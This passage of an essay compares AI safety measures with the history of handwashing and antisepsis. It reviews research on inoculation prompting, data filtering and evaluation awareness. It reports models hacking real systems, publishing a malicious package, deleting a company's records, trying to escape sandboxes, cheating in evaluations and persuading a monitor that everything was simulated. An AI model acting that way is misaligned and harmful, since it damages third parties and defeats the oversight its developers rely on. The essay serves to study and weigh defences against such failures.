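Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the fault less surprising. Training penalises a model more when it gave the correct next word a lower probability, p, and the usual penalty is −ln(p). Suppose the correct answer begins with a Spanish word to which the model gave a probability of 1 per cent. The penalty is about 4.6, so training pushes the model strongly towards Spanish. If the instruction raises the probability to 90 per cent, the penalty is only about 0.1, and training does little to change the model's general habits.

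To test this, Tan and colleagues used a placebo instruction that resembled a working one but didn't mention errors in the code. It didn't prevent emergent misalignment. They also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as explicitly telling the model to speak Spanish, as the theory predicts, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than telling it to use capitals.

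Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out a fault more strongly before training usually prevented it better afterwards. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, no instruction made the model cheat before training, but inoculation still worked. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, also found that their instructions often failed to produce bad advice, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests.

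These experiments neither confirm nor refute Tan's explanation. An instruction could make a bad answer a hundred times more likely and still leave it too rare to appear in a sample, in which case counting bad answers can't detect the change.

MacDiarmid and colleagues have an explanation closer to Betley's. They think a model learns to associate cheating with bad character from the text it is first trained on, and that the instruction breaks this association by making the cheating acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues add that inoculation should then work less well when the association is stronger. Their results fit this prediction, since inoculation left more hidden misalignment after training on Hitler's biography than after training on wrong answers to trivia questions. However, these experiments also differed in their instructions, training examples and measures.

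Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke suggested in February 2026 that part of the effect does not depend on the instruction's content. A model may link what it learns to whatever text comes before every example, and show less of it when that text is missing. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Wichers and colleagues also tried unrelated instructions, such as "Answer in English", and these worked much worse than instructions to show the fault.

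### The fault can come back

Tan and colleagues had already noticed that a prompt could bring the suppressed behaviour back. For example, "You write secure code" made models misaligned if they had been trained on insecure code with the malicious instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found the same effect with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The prompt did not misalign the original model or one trained on secure code.

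One experiment mixed 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer, with 3,000 harmless examples. After ordinary fine-tuning on this mix, the model called itself Hitler in 31 per cent of its answers to questions in the same format. Ten further training runs added the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In seven of them, the rate fell to 1 per cent or less once the instruction was removed. But putting the instruction back made the model claim to be Hitler in nearly every answer. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring the persona back. A different inoculation instruction worked better, and only prompts very close to it restored the persona.

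Anthropic's method may be less vulnerable because it trains a model on answers the model produced itself, whereas much of Dubiński's work used answers from elsewhere. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own false answers to trivia questions, it gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time under the original instruction, compared with 21.6 per cent when another model had written the training answers. Prompts that only resembled the instruction no longer had any effect.

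Anthropic's models also write out their reasoning during training. Dubiński and colleagues found that including such reasoning reduced another model's misalignment from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent when they put the instruction back. But the figure was 6.3 per cent when they removed the reasoning and left only its empty markers, so the reasoning itself may account for only a small part of the improvement.

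O'Brien, Young and colleagues (*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, 2026) applied inoculation at an earlier stage of training, using an invented "quarantine" word. The fault was still easy to trigger. Their measure of misalignment was 0.21 under an ordinary prompt, 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox (a closed environment for testing software), and 0.51 when it mentioned quarantine.

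A modified version of inoculation reduces these accidental triggers. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) started with training sets in which only 5 per cent of examples were free of the fault. They repeated these clean examples to make up a quarter of the training, and paired them with varied, ordinary prompts. The remaining examples kept the inoculation instruction. Across six experiments, the fault appeared less often under prompts that did not request it, and the models kept more of the wanted behaviour. The models still produced the fault when asked for it directly.

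### Evidence from inside the models

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict which prompts would bring back misaligned answers. Their smaller model gave such answers 1.2 per cent of the time with no system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) and 48.1 per cent of the time with the original malicious instruction. For many other prompts, they recorded the model's activations just before it answered and measured how similar these were to its activations during the inoculated training.

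This resemblance predicted misalignment well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for a larger one, where 1 means that two orderings match perfectly. Similarity in the wording or meaning of the prompts gave only 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, on capital letters, similarity of wording had no predictive value, but similarity of activations gave correlations of at least 0.90. This may explain why a prompt with the opposite meaning can bring back a fault, since the model may process it in much the same way as the original instruction. However, Kwon and colleagues did not alter the activations, so they have shown only a correlation.

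Africa and Holmes, who published in the same month, did intervene by inventing a word that users cannot type. They taught a model its meaning with about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the fault and one without, while keeping the rest of the model fixed. They then used the word as the inoculation instruction and deleted it from the finished model. In a test with reckless sports advice, one model trained with an ordinary English inoculation instruction gave misaligned answers 32 per cent of the time when that instruction was typed back in. After training with the invented word instead, the same English instruction produced misaligned answers only 0.1 per cent of the time.

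When Africa and Holmes put the deleted word back, the fault returned, which is good evidence that inoculation had hidden the fault rather than removed it. They also tried about 1,040 typed prompts on the models trained on sports and financial advice, and none produced activations close to those of the deleted word.

Using a new word was not enough by itself. When the researchers gave it the same starting point as "thing" but did not teach the models its meaning, typing "thing" brought the fault back in two of the three models they studied. Without their controls, they might have thought the result came from users being unable to type the new word.

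The method has limits. An automated search with access to a model's internal numbers could still find a strange string of text that brought back much of the fault in one model and about half of it in another. Inoculation with the invented word also did little to stop models from agreeing with users' mistakes. One model accepted wrong answers in 27.4 per cent of cases, compared with 29.8 per cent after training without inoculation.

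That failure shows that much of the mechanism is still unknown. No typed prompt came close to the invented word in that experiment either, yet the model agreed with wrong answers without any trigger. Researchers can now explain fairly well why a hidden fault comes back under some prompts, but not yet why inoculation hides some faults behind an instruction and lets others spread into the model's normal behaviour.

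### Filtering the training data

Filtering is easier to understand, because developers remove harmful material before the model can learn from it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model announced in October 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model's internal numbers and run it. Moonshot cannot recall downloaded copies or control how people use them, so it wanted to limit the model's hacking ability before release.

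*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot noticed its models getting better at hacking as training went on, although nobody was trying to teach them to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the model received the program and a short hint, and had to find a way to run its own code on the target.

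A version trained without filtering solved 90.5 per cent of these tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. Filtering therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model could still exploit most of the flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives a score of 33.3 per cent for the model's predecessor, Kimi K3. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, which would have raised the score by 57.2 points without filtering. Filtering prevented only about a sixth of that rise.

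This is probably because breaking into software uses many of the same skills as writing and repairing it. A model that can read a large program, find its mistakes and test its own ideas needs little training in hacking. Moonshot could have removed more of the ability by also cutting ordinary programming tasks, but that would have made the model less useful.

Filtering may work better on specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data of several models to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on this material. But they could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt. This makes sense, because filtering keeps facts out of the model without reducing its ability to understand a prompt.

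Maini and colleagues report a larger effect on harmful answers. They filtered training text, rewrote harmful passages to explain the danger, added examples of refusals, and labelled unsafe text so that the model could avoid producing more of it. Together, these measures reduced the success rate of attacks on a small model from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. The reduction reflects their combined effect, just as the low mortality in Vienna in 1848 reflected a combination of measures.

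### How the measures compare with Semmelweis and Lister

The grades below are judgements based on the evidence in each case. For the two medical measures, they reflect what people could have known at the time.

| Measure | Strength of results | Clarity of mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Handwashing, 1848 | High: mortality fell steeply, and a second clinic allowed a comparison | Low: Semmelweis was right about hands but wrong about what they carried |
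| Carbolic acid, 1870 | Low to medium: 75 amputations and a historical control | Medium: Lister was right about living germs but wrong about the main route |
| Preference and principle training | High for ordinary requests, low against determined attackers | Low to medium: researchers understand refusal better than other effects |
| Inoculation prompting | High for several faults under ordinary prompts, low when a prompt revives the fault | Medium: experiments show where some faults are hidden, but not why training hides them |
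| Data filtering | Low to medium for hacking, higher for some specialised knowledge | High: the model has less harmful material to learn from |

Inoculation prompting is the closest match to handwashing, because both produced large improvements before anyone had established the mechanism. The AI evidence is better in one respect, since researchers can train the same model with and without the inoculation instruction and repeat the comparison, while Semmelweis had to rely on two clinics that differed in more than washing. But while he counted deaths, AI researchers usually count bad answers to test questions, which may not predict how a model behaves when people use it.

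Both measures also failed in ways that showed something about how they worked. The deaths of October 1847 led Semmelweis to look for sources of the disease other than corpses and extend the washing rule. Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model could pass the standard tests and still have the fault. Africa and Holmes responded by making the trigger impossible to type, which worked for reckless sports advice but not for agreeing with users' mistakes.

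Lister's antisepsis is a closer precedent for filtering in that both had a plausible theory before there was good evidence of a large benefit. But filtering has a simpler mechanism, and Moonshot measured the effect of filtering by comparing two versions of the same model. The comparison showed that developers can have a sound reason to expect a measure to work without knowing how much it will help.

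## Where does the comparison between AI and infection fail?

Semmelweis could count deaths, but AI developers rely on test answers from a model that can read the questions. This is one of several differences between a language model and an infected ward, and each could undermine the case for adopting protections before anyone knows why they work.

### Models that recognise a test

Childbed fever killed women whether or not anyone was comparing the two clinics, but a language model may behave well because something in the prompt reveals that it is being tested, and then behave differently with real users. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". If a safety measure only makes a model better at spotting tests, the model's test results will improve just as they would if the measure worked.

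In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study that ran into this problem. They trained models not to act covertly, for example by hiding from users what they had done, and the models did better in tests afterwards. They also edited the models' written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that reasoning about a test made covert actions less likely, so part of the improvement may have come from models noticing the tests. Remarks about being tested also became more common during reinforcement learning unrelated to covert behaviour.

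Suppose, for example, that a model acts covertly in 10 per cent of cases when it does not detect a test, and never when it does. If it detects 20 per cent of tests before training and 90 per cent afterwards, the measured rate of covert action falls from 8 per cent to 1 per cent, even though its behaviour towards real users has not changed.

Developers usually look for evaluation awareness by having a second model search the first one's written reasoning for remarks about tests. That is becoming less reliable. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5 per cent. Yet unprompted remarks about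 being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. Someone who counted only the remarks would have concluded that awareness was declining. (The question itself may have given the models a hint, so the higher figures don't prove that they recognised the tests at the time.)

Donnelly and colleagues wanted to know whether interpretability could detect that a model recognises a test when it doesn't mention this. They trained an open model on about 164,000 invented documents describing a fictional family of AI systems that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training then removed most discussion of tests from the model's reasoning. The researchers used the symbol to label whether the model believed it was being tested. It appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers to a well-known set of exam questions, but in only 5 per cent of answers to a set of harmful requests.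 When the researchers stated in the system prompt that the harmful requests were part of an evaluation, the figure rose to 94.3 per cent.

The researchers then tried three kinds of interpretability method on the model's activations from before the symbol appeared. None could reliably predict which answers would contain it, although Donnelly and colleagues regard this as an easy case because the model relied on obvious clues. AI researchers do not yet have a test for evaluation awareness comparable to the one Pasteur had in 1879, when he could put a patient's sample in a flask and see whether anything grew.

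The best reply is that a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which only five of twenty-five models showed a gap of more than 1 per cent in how often they complied with requests, depending on whether they seemed to be observed. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that adding or removing remarks about tests had little effect on the answers of open reasoning models. But other researchers found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often. Another team trained models on documents about how safety tests are designed, and the models then scored as safer without mentioning tests. The effect varies between models, so a developer cannot assume that it is small in a new one.

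Some evaluators already treat the problem as serious. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) asks developers to let outside evaluators examine models' internals as well as their answers. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening.

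A similar problem arises in medicine when researchers measure conduct instead of deaths. For example, the Dutch family doctors who were surveyed overstated how often they cleaned their hands. A safety test for a language model also measures conduct, so it is more like that survey than like Semmelweis's mortality table.

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic later recreated the situation in a simulation, in every run where the model took a severely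 harmful action, it had treated something about the situation as fake. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either more or less dangerous in a test than it would be in use.

### Bacteria cannot plan ahead

A capable model might work out what its developers are looking for, whereas the streptococci on a student's hands could not prepare for the chlorine. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* describes a hypothetical change in training after which deception seems rarer, and gives three possible explanations: the model may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would be caught. The essay compares this problem to the case of Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean until investigators uncovered his doping.

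Bacteria adapt, although they do not plan. Stewart (2023) compares AI with the early history of penicillin in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, a case study for the research group AI Impacts. Fleming, who discovered the drug, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little of it would breed resistant microbes. Doctors had already seen resistant *Staphylococcus* infections during the trials of 1942. Within a few years of the war, most *Staphylococcus* infections in hospitals were resistant, and by the late 1960s more than 80 per cent were resistant, both in hospitals and outside them.

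Fleming warned that weak doses of penicillin could produce resistant bacteria. A weak dose kills the bacteria that are easiest to kill and the rest multiply, so resistance can spread without the bacteria intending anything. Training can work in a similar way. If developers penalise deception only when they detect it, a change that hides the deception earns the same reward as one that removes it. A model could therefore become harder to catch without planning to.

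The history of penicillin also shows how knowing a mechanism helps people make predictions. Fleming could predict widespread resistance because he could apply natural selection to what he had seen in a few infections. He also expected drug companies to produce penicillin that patients could swallow at home, which they did in 1951. Another physician wrote in 1944 that penicillin posed less danger of resistance than older drugs, assuming that patients would never be able to treat themselves with it.

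However, resistance is easier to study than deception. By 1942 researchers could expose *Staphylococcus* to penicillin in a laboratory and watch it become resistant, and a resistant microbe does not hide its resistance when tested. Resistance also took years to spread, while a model can change its approach within a single task. When Anthropic used the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident to test a safeguard that blocks dangerous actions, the model often tried to get around the blocks, though only in fairly simple ways.

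A separate monitor, which read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. The model had written that everything was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Antibiotic resistance offers a useful warning about training, but bacteria cannot persuade a doctor that an infection isn't real, the way the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that everything was simulated.

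### Failures with no second trial

After eleven women died in October 1847, Semmelweis extended his washing rule. The change came too late for those women, but the hospital could try again, and the clinic's more than 3,500 births the following year allowed it to see whether the change had worked.

Some AI failures might not allow even that. Cold Takes contrasts AI with car safety, where engineers crash-test cars, drive new models on quiet roads, and recall them if a fault appears. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test of how AI systems would behave if they had the chance to take control from people. The essay compares this with King Lear, who judged his daughters by how they treated him while he still had a kingdom to give away. If the first real test is also the last, a good record in ordinary use is weak evidence of how an AI system would behave once it could take control.

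However, most AI failures so far have been common and recoverable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. Researchers therefore have plenty of failures to learn from without waiting for someone to die.

The incidents Anthropic assessed were more serious, but the company could still investigate them and change its practice. Fifteen systems installed the malicious package before PyPI removed it, less than an hour after it appeared. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found none as severe. It also built a simulated version of the hacking exercise that it could repeat as often as it liked, whereas Semmelweis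 could not rerun October 1847 with a different rule.

This reply works only if the small failures resemble the large ones. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same faults in earlier models and described them in published reports. Its pre-release tests still did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave as it did, partly because Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. If mild cases did not predict a moderately serious one, nobody should be confident that they will predict a catastrophe.

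Stewart adds that the speed of AI development matters. Britain allowed farmers to put antibiotics in animal feed in 1953, and sixteen years passed before an official report called for a partial ban. Resistance also developed slowly, so governments had time to change course. It is much less certain that they would have as long to correct a mistake about AI.

### One kind of cause or many

Germ theory brought together diseases that doctors had treated as separate. It explained why a surgical wound, a mother's womb after childbirth and Kolletschka's cut finger could all lead to similar illness. Hospitals also learned from it that heat would protect patients even from organisms nobody had identified. Misalignment may have no such common cause, and the word may cover several unrelated faults.

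Some evidence supports this. Anthropic looked for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task, and found no single root cause. The models involved in the incidents also went wrong in different ways. Mythos 5 explained away signs that it was on the real internet, while Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise.

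Even evaluation awareness may be several capabilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring it in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. A model that was good at spotting tests did not necessarily have a clear internal representation of them, or change its behaviour when the wording suggested a safety test.

Other evidence points towards shared causes. In emergent misalignment, one narrow fault spreads to unrelated behaviour. Anthropic found something similar when it trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its scoring. In a simplified simulation, that version attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, in 38 per cent of runs, while eight of the company's ordinary models never did. Learning to cheat may therefore cause several kinds of bad behaviour, though probably not all.

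Germ theory also had limits. In 1982 the American biologist Stanley Prusiner proposed that some infections come from prions, misfolded proteins that contain no genes and spread by making normal proteins misfold. Most biologists thought this was impossible. Prions can survive the steam sterilisation that kills bacteria, and surgeons infected patients with instruments that had been sterilised this way.

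AI safety could meet a similar surprise. Staying switched on and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable model might learn to seek both even if developers had removed every bad example from its training data. Filtering would then fail, as sterilisation did against prions, because it targets the wrong kind of cause. This analogy is not evidence that models will develop in this way. Anthropic's experiments suggest that at least some faults respond to better training. A version of Mythos 5 with more training in accepting limits had a median biased-reasoning score of 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4 for the released model.

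A lack of common causes among AI failures matters less for measures that block the harm itself. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had really been cut off from the internet, and that holds whatever was wrong with each model. Handwashing had the same advantage because it removed many kinds of bacteria without anyone having to tell them apart. The comparison with germ theory is weakest for measures such as inoculation prompting, which depend on a particular explanation of why models go wrong.

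### New models every few months

A wash that protected women in June 1847 could be expected to protect women the following June, because their bodies had not changed. AI developers replace their models every few months, often with different data and training methods. Anthropic's results in two simulated scenarios show how much can change. One was the hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and the other was a programming task that the model could not finish without trying to escape a sandbox.

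| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in the hacking exercise but better in the sandbox. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking runs. These differences between models are too large to ignore, even though Anthropic warns that the rates are probably higher than in a fixed test because the program that ran the scenarios was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

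Anthropic's explanation for Mythos 5 is partly that it left out a few training tasks it had developed. These tasks were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model only for stopping. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with the tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more pleasant to use. Anthropic released it and now thinks that dropping the tasks was a mistake. The Royal Navy made a similar error when it replaced lemons with limes, since both changes looked harmless to people who did not know how the original practice worked.

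AI systems can also change for the better. The UK government reports that AISI's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, roughly a forty-fold increase. The testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tried.

Safety measures tested on weak models may also fail on more capable ones, a problem Cold Takes compares to trying to learn about human medicine from laboratory mice. A weak model may be unable to deceive its developers however it was trained, so a measure can seem to prevent deception when the model could not have deceived them anyway.

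Some features persist through at least part of a model's training. Heidari and colleagues examined the internal direction that separates tests from ordinary conversations in a family of open models. They found that it hardly changed during the later stages of training, though it differed noticeably from the one in the original text-predicting model. Nobody has shown that such features survive from one generation to the next. But developers can repeat a test on each new model, whereas no hospital could repeat an epidemic. Success in an older model is a good reason to try the measure again in a newer one, much as success in Vienna was a good reason to try chlorine in Copenhagen.

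### False reassurance and the doomed climber

Handwashing led few people to take greater risks, though it let students go on dissecting corpses before they examined women, which would have been disastrous if the chlorine had not worked. Lister's trust in his spray was a clearer case of false reassurance.

AI companies have more room to take extra risks. A company that trusts a safeguard may let its model send payments, run other companies' software or work for days without supervision. Overestimating the safeguard would do little damage by itself, but it becomes dangerous when the company acts on the estimate. Suppose the company believes that a measure prevents 90 per cent of harmful actions and so gives the model five times as many dangerous tasks. It expects half as much harm as before (5 × 0.1 = 0.5). If the estimate was too high because the model recognised many of the tests, and the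 measure prevents only 50 per cent, there will be two and a half times as much harm as before (5 × 0.5 = 2.5).

The incidents at Anthropic are a small example. Testers normally switch off a model's safeguards against hacking during a hacking exercise, because the safeguards would stop the exercise almost immediately. That seemed safe because everyone believed the exercises were isolated from the internet. When the isolation failed, nothing else was in place to stop the models. The safeguards on a released model would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

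A much more sweeping argument comes from three philosophers, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, which has the subtitle "A Climb to Armageddon?" They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so a friend who wants to limit her injuries should refuse. They think that AI safety measures may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

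1. AI is certain to fail at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

They define a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, so they are not suggesting that a few harmless accidents would stop the climb.

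If safety measures improved faster than AI became dangerous, the first premise would be false, but Cappelen and colleagues doubt this will happen. Every safeguard relies on fallible people at some point, and preventing all harm requires far more precision than causing some. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, it would sometimes fall behind, and the later that happened, the worse the result would be. These are reasonable grounds for pessimism, but they do not make failure certain.

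The argument's weak point is its focus on the first failure, since AI can fail more than once. Suppose AI becomes one unit more powerful each year, and a failure does damage equal to its power at the time. Without safety measures it has a 50 per cent chance of failing in any year, and with them 10 per cent. On average, the first failure comes in the second year without the measures and in the tenth year with them, so it does five times as much damage with them. But over the first ten years, the expected total damage is 27.5 units without the measures and 5.5 with them. Withholding safety measures is better only if an early disaster stops AI from becoming more powerful, or at least greatly slows its growth.

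Cappelen and colleagues accept that preventing a small disaster can be right even if the first disaster to occur is then larger. If a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, they agree that one should save the village. But they argue that AI may be different. An early disaster could lead people to take precautions that prevent a later one, while AI that seems safe may attract more funding and become dangerous sooner. The second possibility is false reassurance across a whole industry, and it is the most plausible part of their case.

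There is little evidence that early failures slow anyone down. One of the four Claude incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August, so nobody could learn from it for seven months. People would certainly notice a disaster that killed 10,000 people, but it is hard to see why anyone should accept those deaths for the chance of a lesson when we can already study many smaller failures.

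The philosophers exempt the sterilising of surgical instruments from their argument, on the grounds that it does not obviously make the instruments more dangerous over time. But surgery fits their pattern better than they allow. Once surgeons trusted themselves to prevent infection, they began cutting through healthy bones to straighten them and routinely opening the abdomen. They took greater risks, and their patients were better off for it. The harm was limited because one failed operation harmed one patient. If a failure of powerful AI could harm millions, a company has less reason to expect that bolder use will turn out as well.

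Cappelen and colleagues also concede that handles fixed to the cliff may be worth providing, because the climber can grab them as she falls, even though they let her go higher. Monitors that block dangerous actions and isolation from the internet are more like handles than chalk, because they limit the damage when a model misbehaves. Training that only makes misbehaviour rarer does not limit the damage when it fails.

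### Which differences count against early adoption

Evaluation awareness, adaptation, the variety of causes and the turnover of models are mainly reasons to have less confidence in good results. They might lead a developer to lower her estimate of the chance that a measure works from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. For a low-burden measure against a serious harm, 20 per cent is still enough under the rule that justified using chlorine in Vienna at 5 per cent. These doubts are reasons not to adopt a measure only if it might make matters worse, for example by teaching a model to hide a fault that monitors would otherwise have caught.

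The possibility of irreversible failure strengthens the case for early use of measures that require few resources, because there is more harm to prevent and nobody can wait to count the deaths. It also makes relying on those measures more dangerous, since the first clear sign that one does not work might come too late.

False reassurance is the difference that most directly weakens the case for early adoption, though how much depends on what the developer does next. A company that adds inoculation prompting and stays as careful as before loses little if the method turns out to be useless. But if it also gives the model wider access because of good test results, its users could end up in more danger than if it had never adopted the method.

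## How should unexplained AI safety measures be tested and required?

A company can adopt inoculation prompting on its own judgement and drop it from the next model if it doesn't work well. A government needs better reasons to make a measure compulsory, because every company then bears the cost and laws are slow to change. Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should wait for and whether that evidence must include an explanation of what happens inside the model.

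### Acting too early or too late

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than a hundred experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

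Vienna faced the dangers of both fixing a rule in law too early and waiting too long for an explanation. A law passed in June 1847 could only have copied Semmelweis's first rule, which let doctors use plain soap between patients. He changed that rule soon after the deaths of October, but a ministry might have taken years to do so. Waiting for bacteriologists to find the streptococcus would have delayed the clinic by about three decades.

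In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding evidence before passing any rules can prevent the evidence from appearing. AI companies hold much of the information that outsiders would need. For example, after Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a compulsory nutrition label is process. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules. They list fifteen of these, including incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and outside risk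 assessments.

Their definition of process regulation is a little too broad. It would include a rule that doctors must wash their hands, because the rule governs how they work, but a hospital that follows it without keeping records won't learn whether washing works. Their argument works best for rules that produce information. If Vienna had been required to publish monthly deaths for both clinics, Levy and the Paris editors would have had the comparison they lacked, and nobody would have needed a theory to judge whether washing worked.

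One article that Casper and colleagues criticize is by Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, and sixteen co-authors, who wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the seventeen had industry ties that the article did not list. A notice was later added to the article saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations. The omission is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

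The two sides are also closer than they appear. Bommasani has since urged governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more and protect outside researchers. These proposals all resemble items on the list of fifteen. Both sides would start collecting evidence now, and they differ mainly over how much of it should come before costly restrictions.

Casper and colleagues also warn that industries threatened with regulation often call for more research to gain time. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at a tobacco company, who later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, since the Paris editors were right to want more figures. A fairer test is whether the people asking for evidence help to collect it. Klein failed that test because he fought the commission that would have examined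 Semmelweis's results.

### Does a measure need an explanation first?

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he thought it unacceptable for people to know so little about how powerful AI systems work. He hoped that by 2027 interpretability would reliably detect most problems in a model. He compared the ideal tool to an MRI scanner, which a doctor can use to scan a patient before prescribing a treatment and again afterwards to see whether the treatment is working. On this view, developers can keep using safety measures they do not fully understand, and interpretability gives them a second way to check the results.

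Amodei's evidence included an exercise in which Anthropic trained a model with a hidden fault and asked teams of researchers to find it. Three of the four teams succeeded. The fourth could talk to the model but could not see its internal computations or its training data. Because the successful teams had access to both, the exercise does not show how much interpretability contributed.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott were much less hopeful in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that years of work on the small parts of models had produced little of practical use, and that a large model may be too complicated to compress into an explanation a person could follow. They preferred to study broad patterns in a model's activations, as a forecaster studies weather systems without tracking each molecule of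 air.

Later results partly support each side. Africa and Holmes used an invented word for inoculation that worked better than ordinary English, and they designed it from a partial idea of where the fault was. But Donnelly and colleagues could not reliably tell from a model's activations whether it had recognised a test, and Amodei's target still looks some way off.

A legal requirement to explain a safety measure's full mechanism would rule out nearly every current measure, including the preference training that makes chatbots usable. Partial explanations are more realistic, and they are most useful when a company wants to replace a measure with something cheaper, as the Royal Navy did when it switched from lemons to limes.

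### How to test a measure that nobody can explain

The first step is to train matched models. A developer copies a partly trained model and finishes training both copies in the same way, except that only one receives the measure. The copies start out identical, so they match more closely than the two wards of similar patients that *The Lancet* called for. Moonshot made this kind of comparison when it measured how filtering affected Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

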